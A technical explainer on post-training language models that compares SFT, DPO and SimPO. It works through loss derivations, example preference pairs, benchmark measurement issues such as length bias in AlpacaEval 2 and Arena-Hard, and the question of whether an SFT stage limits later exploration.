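# Choosing between SFT, DPO, SimPO and SFT-then-DPO for language models, and whether supervised fine-tuning limits later exploration

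## The training stages, the data and the scores

Pretraining teaches a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large number of documents. The resulting base model continues text and only sometimes answers a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by raising the probability of example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO, 2024) train directly on such pairs. Developers can use either kind of data alone, but they commonly run SFT first and then a preference method. One concern with this sequence is that SFT may narrow what later training can find.

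### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the answer so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Products of many small numbers soon become unwieldy, so practitioners add logarithms instead:

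$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma", a former president. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change, so a recent source is worth checking. The human rater chose GPT-4's answer.

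Suppose a third model splits the short answer into three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.0. If the long answer has 40 tokens at 0.8 each, its log-probability is −8.9, or about one chance in 7,500. The short, wrong answer therefore has a much higher total log-probability, but the long answer has a higher average per token, at −0.22 compared with −0.34. Much of the difference between DPO and SimPO comes from how each handles this effect of length.

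### A base model, an SFT example and a preference pair

A base model given the South African question might name someone and stop, or continue with more quiz questions, because both patterns appear on web pages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows this behaviour with a similar prompt. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of calendar text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

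An SFT example is a prompt and one answer to imitate, such as "Cyril Ramaphosa is the president of South Africa." Training raises the log-probability of the answer's tokens. Nothing in the example marks "Jacob Zuma" as a wrong answer.

A preference pair holds a prompt, a chosen answer (here GPT-4's) and a rejected answer (here Flan-T5's). Liu and colleagues point out that such data are often easier to collect, since people can compare two answers more readily than they can write an ideal one. The label is coarse, though, because it doesn't show why an answer was chosen. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer, more polite and more hedged, so a model trained on many such pairs can learn to write longer answers as well as more accurate ones.

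### From three stages to DPO and SimPO

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on human choices. Labellers picked the best of four continuations. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their picks by giving each text a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring texts. The labels were noisy. On four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

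*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned this into a three-stage pipeline for general assistants. The first stage was SFT on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. In the second, labellers ranked model outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The third stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm raised the probability of those that scored well. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size.

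Training a reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

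The third stage maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy can drift toward strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The penalty also helps preserve variety, because it discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one high-scoring answer.

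*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that the best policy for this objective has a closed form, so a policy and its reference model together define a reward. DPO fits that reward directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model and without sampling answers during training. According to Lambert, the paper appeared in May 2023, but no influential model used DPO until that autumn, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 were trained with it successfully at lower learning rates. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) removed the reference model as well. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and adds a target margin between chosen and rejected answers.

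Reinforcement learning now makes up a large and growing share of post-training for mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the result. Findings about exploration from that setting do not automatically apply to DPO or SimPO, because the two kinds of training get the answers they train on in different ways.

### Measures taken from the model and the data

A **reward-model score** is the number that a separate reward model assigns to an answer. Scores from two reward models are not on a common scale, because the Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores. If the reward model used for evaluation also picked the chosen and rejected answers in the training data, a gain in its scores is weaker evidence of improvement than a gain with an independent judge.

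The **implicit reward** comes from the policy's probabilities. In DPO it is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is positive when an answer is more probable under the policy than under the reference. In SimPO it is β times the answer's average log-probability per token. **Reward accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, and 50% is chance level.

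High reward accuracy in DPO doesn't mean that the policy prefers the chosen answers. In the earlier example, the log-probabilities were −8.9 for the Ramaphosa answer and −1.0 for "Jacob Zuma". Suppose training moves them to −7.9 and −2.0. The pair counts as correct because the chosen answer has become more likely and the rejected one less likely, but the policy is still about 365 times as likely to write "Jacob Zuma" as the Ramaphosa answer. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

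**KL divergence**, introduced earlier as a penalty, also measures how much the policy differs from the reference model. It is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers sampled from the policy, and it equals zero only if the two distributions match.

**Entropy** measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines entropy at one position as the average of $-\log \pi$ over possible next tokens, and the entropy of a whole policy as the mean over the positions of sampled answers. Entropy at a position is 0 when the next token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning run on a search agent in which entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped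 trying alternatives. Very high entropy is also a problem because it goes with incoherent text.

**Pass@k** applies where answers are right or wrong. It is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimate, which draws $n$ answers to a problem, counts the $c$ correct ones and works out the chance that a random set of $k$ contains a success:

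$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 50 correct answers out of 200, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is 0.948. The shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.25)^{10}$ gives 0.944 and underestimates pass@10 on average. Pass@1 reflects how reliable a model is, while pass@k at large $k$ also reflects correct answers that the model rarely produces. Training can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large $k$.

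### Win rates, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

Most questions put to an assistant have no single correct answer, so researchers compare models by **win rate**, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed opponent's. Human judges are slow and expensive, and another language model usually takes their place. Two benchmarks of this kind dominate the comparisons of DPO with SimPO. Their settings, as Meng and colleagues used them, were:

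| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805, from five datasets | 500, mostly technical problems |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Result | Raw and length-controlled win rate | Win rate |

On AlpacaEval, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts. The win rate depends heavily on answer length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

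They correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from which model wrote the answer, how much the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is for the opponent. Setting the length term to zero gives the **length-controlled win rate**, an estimate of the result if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the same test gave a range of 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

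The correction does not fully remove the effect of answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of one 8-billion-parameter model varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. A gap of two or three points between recipes could therefore come from answer length.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and drew two prompts from each of 250 high-quality topics. The judge model generates its own answer to a prompt, then compares two models' answers on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders to cancel any advantage of coming first. The standard win rate is not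 corrected for answer length.

Chance also affects scores based on 500 prompts. Near a win rate of 50%, 500 independent yes-or-no verdicts have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. Both opponents are now old models. The benchmarks are still useful for comparing recipes applied to the same starting model, but much less useful for judging a model by current standards.

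### Two senses of exploration

DPO and SimPO are normally used offline, which means they train on a fixed file of pairs and draw no new answers. Exploration can then only mean that some answers become more likely as the model's weights change, including answers outside the file. Training on the South African pair would probably raise the probability of a plain "Cyril Ramaphosa", which appears nowhere in the data, and it might make some bad answers more likely too. No judge scores these unseen answers during training, so nothing corrects the bad ones. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) suggests that static data may limit exploration in DPO and so hurt the result. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that offline methods are limited to behaviour that the initial model and the preference data support well.

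However, the data can contain answers that the model would hardly ever write. In the example, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer, and a much weaker model can train on it without first producing it.

In the other sense, exploration means sampling, as in PPO and online DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a cycle in which the current policy writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and worst become a new pair, and the DPO loss is applied. Both methods get feedback only on the answers they sample. If a good answer has one chance in a thousand, eight samples will include it 0.8% of the time, and it takes about 693 samples to have an even chance of seeing it. Success with similar answers can raise those odds as training goes on.

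Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because nothing steers sampling towards novel answers, and they prove that it can fail badly. Their example has two possible answers, and the reference model gives the better one very little probability. With constant probability, online DPO stays well short of the best policy for at least $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. At β = 0.05 that is about six rounds, and at β = 0.01 about 134,000. They built this worst case for the proof, and real tasks may need fewer rounds. Their method, XPO, adds a bonus to the DPO loss that pushes the policy towards less familiar answers.

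The starting model still matters when training uses an exploration bonus. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove, for a simplified class of models, that deliberate exploration can reduce the number of reward labels needed, but that computing time still grows with coverage, up to a limit set by β. Coverage is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the reference model before a good one turns up by chance. The reference model is often the SFT model, so SFT can shorten the search by making good answers more likely, or lengthen it by making an unusual good answer rarer.

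## What the SFT, DPO and SimPO losses do

A loss is a number that training makes smaller by changing the model's weights, and its gradient gives the direction of the change. The losses of SFT, DPO and SimPO all use the log-probabilities of answers. They differ in which answers they include and in what they compare them with. One preference pair, with invented numbers, is enough to show how:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
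|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 20 | 40 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −30 | −40 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −28 | −44 |
| Average per token, reference model | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Average per token, policy | −1.4 | −1.1 |

The reference model here is the SFT model, and the policy is the same model partway through preference training. Training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected answer's by 4.

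### The SFT loss

SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the example answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The subscript θ stands for the weights that training changes. For the pair above, the loss is 28, or 1.4 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.25. The loss doesn't depend on the rejected answer, so it would still be 28 if that answer's log-probability were −4 instead of −44.

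The gradient is $-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, so each training step makes every token of the example more likely. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities. SFT raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The upward push is 0.75 for a correct token with probability 0.25, but only 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Most of the training signal therefore comes from tokens to which the model gave low probability.

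Probabilities sum to one, so as the example answer gains probability, other answers must lose it, and the SFT loss treats good and bad alternatives alike. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* that if the SFT loss reaches zero, the example answer has probability 1 and every alternative has probability 0. This applies when the data contain one answer per prompt. If they contain several, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs.

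SFT on chosen answers also does little to teach a model which of two answers is better. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen answers from preference data. This did not significantly raise the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more probable than the rejected one. The two answers to a prompt often resemble each other, so training on one can raise the probability of both.

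### Deriving DPO from the KL-regularised objective

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from the KL-penalised reward objective of reinforcement learning. Lambert gives the intermediate algebra in five steps. The formulas in these steps leave out the prompt $x$ because it is the same throughout.

**1. Put both terms under one average.** KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so the objective is

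$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}$.

**2. Find the best policy.** Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model's probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

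The normaliser $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and is the same for every answer to a prompt. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$. Since $\log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, the best policy is $\pi^*$.

A smaller β lets the same difference in reward move the policy further from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 10%. If the better answer's reward is higher by 1, the best policy gives it a probability of 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1.

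**3. Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

This isn't usable yet, because $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ answers that are exactly 20 tokens long.

**4. Compare two answers.** The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers share the prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z$, and it cancels:

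$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

**5. Fit the policy to the observed choices.** Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)$$

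Here $\Delta_w$ is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the corresponding change for the rejected answer.

Dropping $Z$ loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same choices and have the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Under mild assumptions, each reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has a policy that represents it, up to such an amount.

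### The DPO loss and gradient on the example pair

A DPO implementation needs four log-probabilities per pair, one for each answer under each model. In the example, the chosen answer's log-probability is 2 higher under the policy than under the reference, and the rejected answer's is 4 lower. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.4, so the margin is 0.6 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.6) = 0.44$. At the start of DPO, the policy is identical to the reference, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69.

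The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $w = \sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$ and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Each step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down. The weight $w$ is large when the implicit reward orders the pair wrongly. It starts at 0.5, is 0.35 for the example pair at its current margin of 0.6, and would be 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the policy already separates well contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they trained it without this weight.

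They also tested whether the loss works in practice as derived. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even PPO with direct access to the true reward. This is good evidence that DPO works on a small model with clean labels.

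### What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

The derivation describes a best policy over all possible answers, but the data cover only two answers per prompt. Yin and colleagues illustrate the gap with a prompt that has three possible answers and a dataset with one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

| | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
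| A policy with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The policy with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss is zero when the rejected answer has zero probability, regardless of where that probability went. Here it went to the unlabelled answer $y_3$. The chosen answer $y_1$ also became less likely, which is common in real DPO runs. A policy with probabilities 0.9, 0 and 0.1 would have the same DPO loss. The policy that training reaches depends on how the network generalises, and $y_3$ might be better or worse than $y_1$.

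Yin and colleagues expect this freedom to help where the chosen answer is good but can still be improved, as with code that could always run faster, and to hurt where the chosen answer is already correct. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive the same limit from the objective, proving that DPO's version of the KL-regularised problem covers only the two labelled answers in each pair, while reinforcement learning covers any answer the policy can generate.

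In their experiment on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. Rising accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when to stop a DPO run. While the policy was still close to the reference, DPO had a higher win rate than reinforcement learning with a learned reward model at equal KL divergence.

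The link between β and the final policy is also looser than the derivation suggests. Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a single pair when the true share α of people who prefer the chosen answer is known:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 75% of people preferred the chosen answer in the example, the ideal margin would be log 3, or 1.10. The current margin of 0.6 corresponds to a 65% preference. But most datasets record one verdict per pair, and the loss treats it as certain (α = 1). The ideal ratio is then infinite, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. With one hard label per pair, how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as β. Lambert's statement that DPO steps exactly to the solution set by β holds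 for the ideal objective.

DPO's implicit reward can also be less accurate than a separate reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compares the two on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same data order and hyperparameters except for β. The implicit reward was less accurate on validation pairs at all three model sizes, over four random seeds. This may be because a difference between two models' log-probabilities is harder to optimise than a score from a dedicated output layer. Training may fail to find a suitable policy even though Rafailov and colleagues' theorem guarantees that one exists.

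### SimPO's per-token average and margin

SimPO's loss needs no reference model. It takes the per-token scores of the two answers and subtracts a fixed margin γ from their difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad a_w = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $a_w$ is the chosen answer's average log-probability per token, and $a_l$ is the same average for the rejected answer.

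He and colleagues describe SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference. If the reference model gave both answers the same probability, its two terms would cancel and leave the policy's total log-probabilities. These totals are a poor score because every extra token lowers them. Meng and colleagues argue that when the chosen answer is the longer one, the model has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to rank it first. SimPO removes the need for this by dividing each total by the answer's length. DPO's reference model partly corrects for length, because a long answer has a low log-probability under both models and much of the effect cancels in the ratio.

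In the example, the averages are −1.4 and −1.1. With β = 2, the scores are −2.8 and −2.2, a difference of −0.6. Subtracting γ = 1 gives −1.6, and the loss is 1.78. The loss for the reference model would be 2.13, so training has made progress on this pair by SimPO's measure too, but the rejected response still scores higher than the preferred one.

The margin γ is an offset, so the loss keeps falling as the difference between the scores grows past γ. When the difference equals γ, the loss is 0.69, the same as DPO's loss for an untrained policy. In the example, the loss reaches 0.69 when the chosen answer's average exceeds the rejected one's by γ/β = 0.5. If the rejected answer stays at −1.1 per token, the chosen answer has to rise from −1.4 to −0.6.

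β values are not comparable between DPO and SimPO, because DPO multiplies β by changes in the log-probability of a whole answer, while SimPO multiplies it by the average log-probability per token, which is usually much smaller. SimPO has no term that refers to the starting model, but Meng and colleagues still measured a reasonably small KL divergence from the starting model. They attribute this to low learning rates, varied preference data and the robustness of pretrained models. They warn that, without such a term, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text gets worse.

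SimPO's gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\, s \left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

The weight $s$ is σ of minus the margin, or 0.83 for the example. The three losses then treat the pair as follows:

| | SFT | DPO (β = 0.1) | SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen answer | −28 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
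| Score of the rejected answer | not used | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Margin | none | 0.6 | −1.6 |
| Loss | 28 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| Upward weight on each chosen token | 1 | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| Downward weight on each rejected token | 0 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

The sizes of the losses aren't comparable across columns, and Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels a gradient's overall scale, so the balance between the two answers matters more. DPO gives every token the same weight, so the 40-token rejected answer gets twice the total weight of the 20-token chosen one, while SimPO gives both answers equal total weight. Meng and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that DPO can exploit length, because longer answers dominate its updates.

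### Removing each of SimPO's changes

Meng and colleagues tested the two changes by removing them one at a time. In their Mistral-Base setting, they trained Mistral-7B with SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and then on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, where an AI model had rated the answers. Their Mistral-Instruct setting started from a released chat model, which also wrote the answers in the pairs. The columns give the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard, in per cent:

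| | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO in full | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| Without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| With γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |

Length normalisation is the most important part of SimPO's loss. Removing it lowers SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.6 points in the Base setting, to below DPO's, and the model writes long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with normalisation.

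The example pair shows part of the cause. If SimPO used total log-probabilities, with the same β and γ, the margin would be 2 × (−28 + 44) − 1 = 31 and the loss would be practically zero. The model would therefore learn almost nothing from this pair, in which the chosen answer is shorter. The training signal would come mainly from pairs with a longer chosen answer, which would train the model to favour longer answers.

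Removing the margin γ lowered the win rate by 4.7 points in the Base setting, where γ had been 1.6, but by only 1.2 points in the Instruct setting, where γ had been 0.3. The drop in the Instruct setting is smaller than the standard deviation of the win rate there, which was about 1.4 points.

Increasing the margin helps only up to a point. As Meng and colleagues increased γ, reward accuracy kept rising, but the win rate rose and then fell. Large margins also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers, and too large a margin could make the model degenerate. As in He and colleagues' DPO runs, ranking fixed pairs more accurately stopped improving the model's answers.

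### Why DPO and SimPO disagree about the example pair

DPO measures change from the reference model, as in the South African example, so it counts this pair as correctly ordered. SimPO uses the policy's current average per token, which is still 0.3 higher for the rejected answer. The gap was 0.5 in the reference model, so training has narrowed it but not closed it. DPO's loss doesn't reflect that starting gap, and it gives the pair less weight as the DPO margin grows, whichever answer has the higher average.

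Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO ordered correctly by its own reward, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability. In SimPO the two orderings always agree, because the reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a constant.

They argue that this matters because the average is close to the quantity that guides generation, while DPO trains on a different quantity. One weakness in this argument is that a model that samples token by token produces each answer with its total probability, and by that measure the chosen answer in the example is about nine million times as likely as the rejected one. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

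Total probability isn't a good measure either. A particular 40-token answer can be very unlikely even if the model usually writes answers of about that length, because there are so many possible answers that long. The average per token is a rough way to compare answers of different lengths, but it doesn't predict how often the model will write each one.

Models trained with DPO often fail to give the chosen answer a higher total or average log-probability than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B-DPO on validation pairs from AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences between model answers. The chosen answer had the higher total log-probability in 42% of pairs and the higher average in 54%. They attribute much of this to pairs that the reference model already ranked wrongly, which DPO rarely corrects.

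The ablations give some idea of how much the mismatch matters. With γ = 0, SimPO differs from DPO mainly in its reward, and it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.7 points in the Base setting and 4.1 in the Instruct setting. The 1.7-point gap is small relative to the standard deviation of about one point. Most of SimPO's 6.4-point advantage over DPO in the Base setting therefore depended on the margin rather than on fixing the mismatch alone.

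### SFT as a special case of implicit-reward learning

DPO's implicit reward is defined for any policy and reference model, so it also applies to SFT, with the base model as the reference. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$. SFT raises the first term for example answers, and training can't change the second, so SFT raises their implicit reward. DPO instead raises the difference in implicit reward between two answers.

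Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive this link from a more general problem. They begin with imitation learning, in which the policy should match an expert's behaviour while staying close to the base model:

$$\min_\pi \; D_f(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_E) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_E$ describe how often the policy and the expert produce each token in each context, and $D_f$ measures the distance between them. The problem can be rewritten as a search for a reward function, with the KL-regularised objective inside it. Substituting the closed-form solution of that inner objective leaves a formula that depends only on the policy. If $D_f$ is total variation (half the summed absolute difference between two distributions), the formula reduces to $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus terms that the derivation treats as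 constant, so maximising it is ordinary SFT.

The result depends on using total variation as the distance measure, and other measures lead to different losses. Also, the step that produces the SFT loss is exact only while the implicit reward stays between −½ and ½, and nothing in SFT keeps the reward in that range.

The objective began with a penalty for leaving the base model, but the reference model appears in the SFT loss only as a constant. It therefore has no effect on the gradient, and nothing in the loss keeps the policy near the base model. Wang and colleagues compensated with smaller training steps, cutting the usual SFT learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B. They did not change the settings of the preference stage.

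Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, measured after the preference stage, rose from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral with DPO, from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama with DPO, and from 23.5% to 28.5% for Llama with SimPO. But Mistral with SimPO fell from 22.6% to 14.9% on Arena-Hard. The baselines were Meng and colleagues' published models, which were trained with different software, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference. Better tuning of the SFT stage could also produce such gains even if the theory is wrong.

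They also tried two SFT losses, derived from other distance measures, that still pull the model toward the base model. On AlpacaEval 2, the resulting models scored slightly lower after SFT but higher after DPO. Mistral's score after DPO rose from 21.5% to 23.1% with one loss and 23.6% with the other. Llama gained only 0.7 and 0.2 points, too little to mean much. Still, the Mistral results suggest that the highest-scoring SFT checkpoint isn't always the best starting point for DPO.

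The SFT and DPO losses share a kind of reward, but SFT has no rejected answer to learn from, and its optimum differs from DPO's, as the three-answer example shows. When Wang and colleagues combined the two losses in a single objective, every configuration they tried gave poor results. They also split the SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated between the two kinds of training. The length-controlled win rate rose to 8.1%, 11.9% and 13.3% after the first three DPO stages, but the SFT stage after each one brought it back to about 5%, and the fourth DPO stage did not raise it again. Wang and colleagues suggest that joint training may work better on tasks where the example answers are close to optimal.

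## Whether to run SFT first, and how much

DPO and SimPO can start from any model that assigns probabilities to answers, including a base model. A developer with a base model can therefore go straight to preference training or run a short or long SFT stage first. This decision comes before choosing settings for the preference loss, because it determines how many example answers and preference pairs to collect.

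For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the evidence mostly favours a short SFT stage. Skipping SFT usually makes results much worse, and on chat benchmarks 10,000 to 20,000 examples bring nearly all of the benefit. Teaching a model new skills can take far more examples.

### Preference training straight from a base model

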